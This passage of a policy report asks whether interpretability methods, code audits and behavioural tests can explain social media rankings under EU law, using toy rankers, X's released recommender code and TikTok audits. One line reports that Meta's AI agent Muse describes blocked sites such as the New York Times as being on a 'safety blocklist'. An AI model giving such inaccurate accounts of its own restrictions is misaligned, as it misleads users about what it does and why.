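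The first method is lenient, because a circuit can compute the rule on its own even if the full network does not rely on it. But the 159 matches also passed a stricter test based on interventions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a related test on real language models answering questions. Alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Ranking models mostly make uncertain predictions, such as a 10% chance of a like, so this result gives platforms only limited reassurance.

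An analyst who finds a working circuit can say that it is one circuit producing the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that calling it the only one is a separate claim, which the usual evidence does not support.

### The same tool with a different seed

Analysts must train a sparse autoencoder before using it, and training starts from random numbers set by a value called a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and compared the learned features. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other run pointed in nearly the same direction. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. For a much smaller model, two runs shared 42%, and even after nine runs, about 35% of one run's features had appeared in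 no other. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so an analyst could not tell from a feature's label whether it was unmatched.

Smaller autoencoders give more repeatable results, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also found. The studies used different models and somewhat different matching rules, but the trend is clear:

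| Number of features | Matched under another seed | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 92% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| About 33,000 | 54% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| About 33,000 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| About 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

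If recommenders behave the same way, Klenitskiy and colleagues' film autoencoder, with 2,048 features, should be among the more repeatable autoencoders. But a platform that wanted a detailed account of a large feed model would need a larger autoencoder.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives partly reassuring evidence. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. As a group, they covered much the same part of the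 model's state in every run, which suggests that each autoencoder divided the same information differently.

An analyst could therefore train several autoencoders and report only the features that recur, which would also guard against meaningless results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2, the features could still score well under automatic labelling, but few recurred across random seeds.

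Unstable features tend to be rare, but a rare feature can still matter in law. For example, a feature that responds to a few thousand distressed teenagers could matter even though it would hardly affect a feed's average accuracy.

### Basic units and missing information

Analysts also have to choose how many features to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders pick up information that smaller ones miss, but also merge simple features into compound ones. They broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany. To describe three shapes in three colours, a small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each shape and one for each colour, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

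One auditor of a film service could therefore report "Japanese animation" as one criterion while another reports it as two, and neither would be wrong. This choice affects which criterion looks most significant, as does the way input signals are grouped.

The features also leave out part of the model's state. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of designs, the reconstructions omitted between 10% and 17% of the variation in the state. The design with the fewest unstable features also left out more than most. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's state with the reconstruction and scored how well the model worked, with 0% for its performance when the state is deleted and 100% for its performance when the state is unchanged. The score rose from 91.5% with 768 features to 98% with about 98,000.

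Even a 2% error can matter, because rankings depend on small differences. On the quiet evening in the toy ranker, a viewer who only follows the author sees our post because its score of 0.20 beats a rival's 0.18. If the reconstruction lowered our post's score by 0.03, the post would disappear from the screen.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the missing information matters in practice. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe on the model's real state worked almost perfectly. A detector that used a single learned feature could not even fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 fitted them but did worse on the new disguises. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of that state also did worse,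 which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it kept them as a tool and had found them useful for spotting flaws in its data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such tasks with simpler methods.

In a public exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the detector test could not show whether the features were complete, because even a perfect set might not make a better detector. The objection is fair, but it does not explain why the reconstruction did worse than the real state. Marks accepts that the features are more like useful clusters than an exact account of the model. For an auditor, they are therefore a source of leads to test by other means.

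### Circuits under different settings

Circuit-finding tools do not need a trained autoencoder, but their results depend on the examples and settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard searched for a circuit in each of 100 random resamples of their data and compared the results. Across three language models and three tasks, an average of 56% of the connections found in either of two circuits appeared in both. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap would each share about 72% of their connections with the other. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap to below 10%. The researchers tentatively suggest 80% overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

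*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined what such differences would mean for a legal filing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale studied how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence, and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to switch off a part of the model and how to measure the effect. All the options came from published work. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a statement for the filing about whether the work happened in early, middle or late layers and how many parts shared it.

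Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the computation happens in early layers, and the next most common was that it happens in late layers. Two analysts who agreed in advance on how to measure the effect, the most influential choice, would still have a 59% chance of disagreeing.

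This overstates the problem for platforms, because an Article 27 notice would never mention layers. Mahale also tested statements meant for people affected by a decision, which begin by naming the part of the input that mattered. In the coarsest version, with only two possible statements, 73% of the analyses gave the same one. Mahale's loosest standard requires at least 80% to agree. The study covers one small model and one task, and nobody has shown whether a ranking model would do better or worse.

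Two analysts who name different parts could still be describing the same thing, because different circuits may carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found. Mahale checked for this and found almost no relationship between what the different circuits did, so this defence does not work in that case.

Some newer methods are more consistent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents one whose circuits change less when the analyst resamples the data, without becoming less faithful to the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves out parts that cannot be placed reliably and proves that the remaining circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) breaks down learned weights instead of internal states, and reports strong agreement between two random seeds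 on a small language model. But faithfulness probably matters more than agreement, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cautions, because two auditors who follow the same flawed procedure will agree with each other.

### Tests with a stated error rate

A better approach for legal evidence is to test one precise claim and limit the chance of wrongly confirming it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, set out how to do this. The analyst states a claim, such as "some group of at most three attention heads carries the answer in over 90% of cases", and chooses an acceptable error rate. The analyst then intervenes repeatedly until the results rule out, at that error rate, every mechanism that would make the claim false. The average number of interventions is at least

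log(1/α) / D*

where α is the error rate and D* is the information each intervention provides, on average, for telling the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If α is 5% and D* is 0.01, the analyst needs at least 300 interventions. If D* is zero, no number is enough. That is the case for an outsider trying to tell apart two versions of the toy ranker that give every viewer the same score. An auditor who can switch off parts of the model has access to more informative tests.

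The researchers tried this on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion learned weights and confirmed 220 of 223 claims. They had predicted a range for the cost of each, and about nine in ten fell within it. So two analysts could agree on a claim about a large model even if they would draw different circuits.

The result still depends on how the analyst words the claim. Five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed each needed two attention heads to carry the answer at one threshold, but at 95% some needed three. Showing that one small group of heads is enough is also much easier than showing that no other group is, because GPT-2's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

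### Two formulas for the same feed

Even if two analysts agreed completely about one model, their account might not fit the next version. Suppose the platform retrains the toy ranker, and the new model computes

score = 0.10 + 0.40 × follows − 0.30 × (follows but has never replied)

This is the penalty network from the patching example. All four scores stay the same, so every feed does too, but a penalty for never having replied replaces the bonus for having replied.

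The difference affects any measure of importance that relies on the model's internal parts. Across the 1,000 viewers, the parts contribute these amounts on average:

| Part of the formula | Model with a bonus | Model with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat amount | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Follows the author | 0.021 | 0.084 |
| Bonus or penalty | 0.021 | −0.042 |
| Average score | 0.142 | 0.142 |

An analyst who compared the parts by size would rate them as equally important in the first model, but would rate following as twice as important as the penalty in the second. Shapley values would be the same for both models, provided the analyst treated unknown signals the same way each time, because they depend only on the four scores. Attribution is therefore the safer basis here for a statement about relative importance, despite its other problems.

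Two honest companies could also publish different notices. One might write, "We give a boost to people you have replied to", and the other, "We show you less from people you follow but never reply to". The second sounds harsher and might push users to reply more. Recital 24 of the P2B regulation mentions "demotion mechanisms", so a marketplace with the penalty version might think it had to disclose more. A better notice would be true of both models: "Among the people you follow, we rank those you have replied to above those you haven't." The company would not have to change that notice, or give sellers 15 days' warning of a change, just because retraining had turned a bonus into a penalty.

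Real networks change in this way. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recounts a 2001 experiment in which the statistician Leo Breiman trained a network 100 times from different starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, "each of which gave a different picture". He and colleagues trained 30 small networks that all performed a task perfectly. Ten of them needed two units to carry the key information, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

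But some mechanisms recur across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared language models trained from different seeds, looking for attention heads that focus on the previous word. These heads formed at about the same stage of training each time, but in different places. A description of what a part does may therefore still apply to a model from another training run, even if the part's location has changed.

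The internal difference matters to anyone changing the model. If engineers halved the bonus in the first version, the figure for viewers with both signals would drop from 0.50 to 0.35. If they halved the penalty in the second, the figure for viewers who only follow would rise from 0.20 to 0.35. A regulator overseeing such a change would need an analysis of the current version. In a tampering case, an expert who found a new part in a later model could retrain the earlier model several times to see whether ordinary training produces the same part.

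### Which claims would a second examiner confirm?

Auditors need reasonable assurance, and platforms have to describe the criteria that matter most. The law does not require an explanation of a model to be the only possible one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control what a model does. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic entities but make identical predictions.

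A second analyst is most likely to confirm claims about how changing the inputs affects the score. In both toy models, an earlier reply raises the score by 0.30 for followers and doesn't change it for anyone else. An analyst may need to look inside a large model to learn that this combination is worth testing, but another analyst can then confirm the effect without accepting the first one's account of the internal parts.

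A claim that a certain mechanism exists can also hold when two analysts find different features. Suppose an auditor finds a learned feature in a marketplace's model and shows that switching it off removes the advantage that sellers using the platform's warehouse have over equally fast rivals. A second auditor might train another autoencoder and find two features instead of one. The first result would still stand, because the second auditor could repeat the same intervention on the same model.

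Repeating an intervention does not show what it means, though, so the auditors should also test random features, as Ahmadov and Mansoury did. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind each method. For activation patching, one assumption is that the intervention does not activate a route through the model that is normally inactive.

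Claims that a model has only one mechanism, or that it ignores something, are much harder to confirm. Finding one working circuit does not rule out another, and an autoencoder can miss a feature, as happened with pop music in the Music4All data. Statements about exact locations or the number of reasons behind a recommendation are also poorly suited to a legal notice because they can change with the seed or settings.

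For a second examination, the company would have to keep the model version, its inputs and the features or circuit that the first analyst tested. The second analyst should first repeat the original test, to catch mistakes and selective reporting, and then try other reasonable settings. Mahale's 80% rule could be a starting point for deciding how much agreement is enough, as long as the analysts choose the range of settings before they see the results.

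## How much of a ranking is decided outside the model?

Two examiners could agree completely about what happens inside a ranking model and still not know why a post appeared first, because the platform also gathers candidates, filters them, weights the model's predictions and inserts advertisements. It controls most of these steps with ordinary code and settings. These steps are easiest to study on X because it has published large parts of its recommender code since 2023. Bekavac and Mayer audited the version that X released in September 2025 and published their findings in November 2026.

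Few researchers have done anything similar. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, had inspected source code.

### Working backwards from the feed

The repository contains about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer used X's statements to list the components that were live or new, then worked backwards from the code that assembles the "For You" feed. They checked that the current feed uses each component and traced each piece of information to its source, until they reached code they could read or something X had not published. They used AI models to help find definitions across files, and checked every claim about the code themselves.

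They sorted the components into four levels of inspectability:

- Fully inspectable: the release contains both the rule and its numbers. An example is the formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100.
- Dependent on settings: the rule is public, but X can set the numbers elsewhere. An example is the factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.
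- Interface only: the code calls a model or service that X has not published, such as the one that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model.
- Opaque: only a name appears in the code. An example is the table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to be recommended.

They then followed one reply through the system. The reply's author has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription, and the viewer does not follow the author.

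| Stage | What happens to the reply | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | One of about 35 sources outside the viewer's network retrieves it | How X merges the sources, but not which ones are on |
| First filters | It must be under 48 hours old, not a duplicate and not already seen | Everything |
| Adding information | Services attach the author's checkmark, a similarity score and, if switched on, Grok's labels | Only the requests to those services |
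| Scoring | A model called Navi predicts 15 reactions, and a formula combines them | The formula, but not the model or the live scoring weights |
| Later filters | If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok labels as gore, adult, spam or violent | The filters, but not how Grok chooses the labels |
| Page assembly | X places it among advertisements and other modules | The positions, but not the product behind a video carousel |

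X multiplies a reply's score by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the viewer does not follow its author. If X uses the default values, a reply with both reductions keeps 56% of its original score. To beat an original post by someone the viewer follows, it would need predictions that give it a score 78% higher. Analyzing Navi would not reveal these reductions, because X applies them after scoring.

### Thirteen missing components

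Bekavac and Mayer found 13 components that the current feed's code depends on but the release omits. They include two ranking models, the services that calculate how well a post matches a viewer's interests, and the process that selects evergreen content. Three concern Grok's labels. Another is the set of switches that turn Grok's labels, the second ranking model and the evergreen channels on or off.

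The scoring weights are also missing. X published all 30 of them in the code as 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, so X must load the real ones when the system runs. Outsiders could see that the system predicts whether someone will take a screenshot of a post, but not how much that prediction affects the post's score.

Grok attaches 13 pieces of information to each post, including whether it is spam or "low quality" and how much it resembles "slop". The release does not define these terms. Bekavac and Mayer warn against guessing the criteria from the names. They give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which reports certain blocked websites as being on a "safety blocklist", although the list includes the New York Times and the BBC.

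Grok can also label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for its own statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no published filter or score that uses it. But the system can log how many posts with each label it has shown a user. They could not tell whether unpublished systems use those counts.

X's release also included old code, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. These looked like signs of missing components until Bekavac and Mayer established that the current feed does not use that code. An auditor who compares a platform's notice with its code, as EY did for YouTube, could mistake old code for current code and confirm a criterion that the platform has abandoned.

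Bekavac and Mayer conclude that X would have to publish the live values of its settings, mark which code the feed uses, and update the release whenever the production system changes. For Grok, X would have to release the prompts, the training objectives and the accuracy of each label. Their findings apply only to the published code, so the two researchers cannot tell which mechanisms X has switched on or how often any of them affects a feed.

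### What X released in 2026

X published a rewritten system in a separate repository on 20 January 2026, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation for the new code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* by Musk's AI company xAI, describes two sources of candidate posts and a single transformer, Phoenix, that ranks them. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers thought the release did not help people understand how X works.

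A later release, on 13 August, made the codebase 10 to 15 times bigger and included the scoring weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of these weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying a link to the post 20. Muting the author counts −58.8 and reporting the post −234.

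The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that this viewer will react in that way, not by the number of reactions a post has received. X clarified this the next day, after some readers took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, the predicted chance of a report is less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. A platform that listed its main parameters by weight alone would misleadingly put reports first, because the weights show relative importance only when combined with the model's predictions.

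The August release supplied some of what Bekavac and Mayer had found missing, although they did not analyse the new repository:

| Missing in September 2025 | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scoring weights | Published |
| Ranking model | X published the code for training and running Phoenix, but not the learned weights in live use |
| Prompts for the language model's labels | Still missing |
| Settings that control which components run | Partly published, and some vary between experimental groups |

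*What's missing*, a guide to the release, also lists the advertising auction and several thresholds for how severe a problem must be, which X replaced with 9.99. The rewrite dropped the hand-designed signals, so fewer of the model's inputs have readable names.

Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to compare it with the live system. The European Commission could make that comparison itself with an order under Article 72 of the DSA. Another problem is that X's help pages and transparency materials refer to the older repository, according to Bekavac and Mayer.

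### A reversal with no cause inside the model

Suppose a model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 20% and 0.4%. If a like is worth 1 point and a reply 20, A outscores B, 0.30 to 0.28. If a reply is worth only 15, B outscores A, 0.26 to 0.25.

The order changes when a reply is worth about 16.7 likes. X has been on both sides of that line. Bekavac and Mayer cite a file from the 2023 release in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and in the August 2026 weights it counts 10 times as much:

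| Value of a reply, in likes | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (2023 file) | 0.37 | 0.31 | A |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | A |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.26 | B |
| 10 (August 2026) | 0.20 | 0.24 | B |

(X's real formula has many more terms.)

The model makes the same four predictions in every row. An analyst who traced every circuit behind them would get the same account before and after the reversal. To explain the reversal, the analyst needs the old and new settings, and perhaps the test results or messages that led someone to change them.

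A weight of zero can make part of a mechanistic explanation irrelevant. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's August code gives a weight of 0.0 to the prediction of whether a viewer will linger on a post, and 0.004 to each predicted second of viewing. A perfect account of how the model predicts whether a viewer will linger would not help explain the order of the feed, unless the same internal parts also affected other predictions.

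X seems to have made a change of this kind in July 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that angry replies had led the system to show people more "ragebait", or posts designed to provoke anger. X then multiplied the effect of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends. Bier claimed that this greatly reduced ragebait, but Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* notes that X had not formally responded to the research that prompted his claim, and that Engadget's reporter had not noticed an improvement. Even if the effect was smaller than Bier said, an investigator would not have found its cause inside the model.

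### Candidates, filters, payments and experiments

The 2025 version of X's system gathers about 1,700 posts before it ranks them. A mistake at this stage, or in the code around it, can change what millions of people see. In July 2026, X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts that users did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). If a user had asked why they were seeing so many of these posts, the explanation would have needed to mention the fault.

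Filters can have an even larger effect on authors. Antipov explains that posts with certain safety labels stay visible to an author's followers but are no longer recommended to anyone else. The author still sees the post and gets replies from regular readers, but new readers stop arriving.

X's "Under the Hood" page now lets some users download a summary of the labels X applied to their account or posts in the past month. In September 2026, X also began telling users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). For an author whose audience has suddenly shrunk, such a record is probably more useful than any explanation of the ranking model, even though it doesn't show why X applied a label.

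X can also change the positions of posts after scoring them. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen, and a separate program moves similar posts apart. Another rule can lift a recent post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place.

Advertisers pay for some positions directly. X has kept its auction secret, so outsiders cannot tell why a particular advertisement won its place.

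X can run experiments that give groups of users different settings, and some values for the boost to little-known authors depend on the group. The 2025 code also has an option, off by default, to vary the scoring weights at random for each user and day. If a reply counted 20 for one group and 15 for another, two people with identical histories and predictions would see posts A and B in opposite orders, and neither would know about the experiment. A court hearing a claim by one of them would need the settings that applied to that person at that moment.

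### Feedback over weeks

Some causes are spread over many rankings. In an invented example, a platform fills next week's feed with each topic in proportion to a viewer's interactions this week. Posts about dieting start at 10% of the feed, and the viewer interacts with them twice as often as with other posts:

| Week | Share of the feed about dieting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 31% |
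| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 64% |

The rule and the viewer's tastes stay the same throughout. In week 5, an analyst could truthfully report that the system shows so many dieting posts because most of the viewer's recent interactions were with such posts. But those interactions were partly a result of what the system showed in weeks 2 to 4. No single run of the model reveals this influence, because the model receives only the interactions and uses them as evidence of what the viewer wants.

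The European Commission's objection to repeated videos on TikTok concerns a pattern like this. An investigator would measure it with viewing records or a control group. Mechanistic analysis can help answer a narrower question, such as whether the model responds more strongly to the twentieth interaction with a topic than to the second.

Feedback can also work in a user's favour. When Twitter published its 2023 formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that predicted negative reactions had a high weight, so people could improve their feeds by marking posts they did not want. But better predictions do not guarantee a feed that people would endorse. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You* describes a study of X in which the feed drifted further from users' stated values as the algorithm got better at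 reading their behaviour. If the platform then retrains its model on that behaviour, the learned weights will also reflect the effects of earlier feeds.

### Decisions that have moved into models

Regulators who concentrate on code and settings would miss the decisions that platforms are moving out of readable code and into models. X's blue checkmark is an example. In March 2023, X's public code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. By 2025 X had removed that rule, but the checkmark had become one of the signals that Navi receives. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether it still helped an author, or by how much.

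One suggested behavioural test compares the scores of matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. This would measure the checkmark's direct effect but could miss an indirect one, because X's reputation score, another input to the model, gives accounts flagged as verified the highest starting value. Changing only the checkmark would leave that score as it was. An examiner would have to change both, and might need to look inside the model to find out whether it also infers paid status from other signals.

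Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, made a similar point about the January 2026 code. He called it "less transparent than one might initially assume" in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. A preference that engineers once wrote as a rule can now be part of what the transformer has learned, and publishing the scoring weights does not reveal what it has learned. Except in experiments, those weights are the same for everyone, so they cannot explain why two people with the same candidates see them in different orders. That difference comes mainly from the model's predictions.

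An analysis of the ranking model would also not cover the labels that language models assign to posts. The code for a spam filter may be clear, removing any post that Grok has labelled as spam, but the real decision is which posts get that label. Twitter's 2023 system used a more conventional classifier for abusive posts. Its learned weights were secret, but its design and its eight categories were public.

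A mechanistic explanation of the labelling model could in principle show what it treats as spam. For most purposes, the prompt and a sample of labelled posts that people have checked would be more useful, and an examiner could obtain them sooner. The sample would show how often the model mislabels legitimate posts and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers. An examiner who found such a bias might have a reason to look inside the model for its cause.

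The company would also have to keep the original labels. Grok labels each post once and X stores the result. If an examiner ran Grok again on the same post, even with the right prompt and learned weights, it might produce a different label from the one that led to the post's removal.

Other companies are moving the same way as X. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta is working on merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Kuaishou has already replaced the whole sequence of stages with a generative model in one part of its business. In such a system, engineers who wanted replies to count for less would probably have to retrain the model, and the reversal of posts A and B would then have a cause inside the model.

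## What other evidence is available, and how could it be combined with model explanations?

Even if a platform moves most of its ranking decisions into one large model, outsiders can still test the system by observing what it shows users. The platform can also publish more of its settings, or use a ranker simple enough for people to read. Some of this evidence covers filters, advertisements and other steps that an explanation of the model leaves out, and most of it takes less work to gather than tracing a circuit inside the model does.

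### Simulated accounts and donated data

Testing a feed from outside is difficult because people who differ in one respect usually differ in many others. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, got round this on TikTok by copying accounts. They let one account watch cooking videos, recorded what its app sent to TikTok's servers, and sent the same viewing history from new accounts. In a check, the copies' feeds contained about as much cooking as the original's. The researchers could then give several accounts the same past and vary one action:

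| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Each figure covers 400 videos on two accounts. In 10 of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. But when accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, the topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs. These figures show how much a control changes the feed, which EY's audit of YouTube's feed options did not report. They don't show whether the button lowers a video's score or stops the system from gathering such videos at all. An engineer with access to the logs could find that out quickly.

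*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on X, with 1,120 accounts over 24 days around the US election of November 2024. The accounts followed 14 written personas, and the language model GPT-4o determined how each persona would react to a post. Accounts with the same persona behaved by the same rules but could differ in the age, gender or location that X could see or infer.

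The "For You" feed contained 39% more toxic posts and 23% more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed, with no clear change in left-leaning posts. Age, gender and location had almost no reliable effect when averaged over all personas. But 26 of the 252 effects for individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, and some went in opposite directions. A notice could therefore truthfully describe location as unimportant on average, even though it matters for some users.

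This test cannot show what caused the extra right-leaning posts. The two feeds also draw on different pools of posts, so the difference may arise before the ranking model scores anything. The accounts were all new, and X has since rewritten its system. Morosini and colleagues still argue that such tests are necessary even when a platform publishes its code, because outsiders lack the learned weights and live data needed to verify it.

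A behavioural test can also reveal a problem that an inspection of only the most obvious component, such as a platform's advertising system, would miss. The DSA bans advertising to minors based on profiling, but its definition of advertising covers only content that someone pays the platform to promote. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with a minor and an adult who shared the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over 10 days. They found no sign that TikTok matched paid advertisements to the minors' interests. Other commercial videos, such as influencers' deals with brands, matched those interests five to eight times as strongly as paid advertisements matched the adults' interests.

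Three pairs is a small sample, and simulated people may not behave like real ones. Researchers can instead ask users to donate their histories. *Counting How the Seconds Count* combines donated TikTok histories with bot accounts to study how the feed balances familiar and new material. Donated histories show what people saw, but researchers can't rerun them with one signal changed. Either kind of result can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier tests were hard to reproduce and that their findings often held only briefly.

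### TikTok's "why this video" notices

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) discovered TikTok's false statements about users' comments by comparing the reasons TikTok gave for individual videos with what each account had done. They collected these reasons using automated accounts, some of which only watched videos while others liked, shared or followed.

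The 34% figure for false claims about comments comes from one such account. TikTok also included generic reasons every time, such as "This video is popular in your country". Such reasons may be true, but they cannot explain why one person saw a video and their neighbour did not.

Analysing TikTok's ranking model might not have uncovered the false reason. If a separate program writes the notices, they can be false even when the model works exactly as its engineers describe. The test checked the sentence that users saw, but it could not establish what TikTok should have written instead. That would have required access to the ranking system.

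### Publishing signals, weights and goals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms publish all the data sources they use for ranking and all the scoring weights for the whole system. It recommends treating this as the baseline meaning of "main parameters" in Article 27 of the DSA. Experts could then compare platforms, and they would notice when a company changed the weight it gives to replies. But lawmakers left mandatory disclosure of weights out of the final article, so a court might not accept that reading.

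Published weights show policy choices that no analysis of the ranking model can reveal. But they can mislead without the model's predictions, as X's weight for reports showed. A platform could also publish the average prediction for each reaction, so that readers could multiply it by that reaction's weight.

Companies may object that exact weights are commercially valuable. Marchionini suggests in *Recommender Systems Should Drive Feeds That Consider Long-term Value to People* that platforms could instead report which quarter of the range a weight falls in. That would reveal the rough order of the weights but could hide changes that matter. In the X example, posts A and B swap places when the weight of a reply drops from 20 likes to 15, yet that weight might well stay in the top quarter.

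The proposal also covers the metrics companies use to judge the teams that build their recommender systems. This part may be the most useful for meeting the duty to give reasons, at least where a company tunes its weights automatically, as Instagram does.

To measure long-term effects on people, the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. A company could learn from this whether its changes leave people more or less satisfied, but not which of the model's learned patterns was responsible, particularly if it had made several hundred changes during the year.

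### Rankers designed to be readable

A platform could use a model whose formula people can follow, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. In the simplest kind, each input signal has its own curve that shows how many points it adds, and the score is the sum. Anyone with the inputs can recalculate the score, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

The toy ranker shows what can go wrong with a formula that treats signals separately. The closest such formula, fitted to all 1,000 viewers, is about

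score = 0.097 + 0.121 × follows + 0.248 × has replied

The formula accounts for 93% of the variation in the scores, but it gives the ten viewers who have replied without following the author more than three times their proper score. A platform that switched to this formula would have a slightly different ranker. If the platform kept the old ranker and used the formula only to write its notice, it would wrongly tell users that a reply counts on its own.

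Adding one term for the combination removes the error completely. Lucchese and colleagues applied the same idea to search in 2022 with a ranker called ILMART, which learns a curve for each signal and adds terms for a limited number of signal pairs. On three public datasets, it improved ranking accuracy by up to 8% over the best earlier readable ranker. Much of the accuracy lost by making a ranker readable therefore seems to come from forbidding combinations. Some loss can remain when the original model is a transformer, since the formula that Lu and colleagues extracted from a search ranker ordered documents less accurately than the ranker did.

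A readable formula also needs readable inputs. If one of them is an embedding, or a language model's judgement that a post is "low quality", the platform still has to explain how that input was produced. Airbnb's engineers, for example, would again have to condense each guest's history into named signals. A platform that rejects a readable ranker for its live feed could still build one for comparison, to measure how much accuracy it gains from the opaque model.

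### Which methods fit which duties?

Legal scholars disagree about how far explanation methods can be matched to legal duties. In 2021 Bibal and colleagues distinguished several levels of explanation that the law may require: the main features behind a decision, all the features, an account of how they combined, or a representation of the whole model. A main-parameters notice seems to need only the first, although the duty to give reasons goes further. In 2022 Hacker and Passoth sorted explanations by purpose into those that help people exercise their rights, technical ones, and those meant to protect people or companies.

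*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and the absence of false positives, then weights the ratings by what each article of the AI Act requires. SHAP has the highest overall score for all three sets of duties. One set covers technical documentation, which, like an Article 27 notice, describes a system in general. For that set, SHAP scores 0.76 out of 1, and the next two methods score 0.73 and 0.70.

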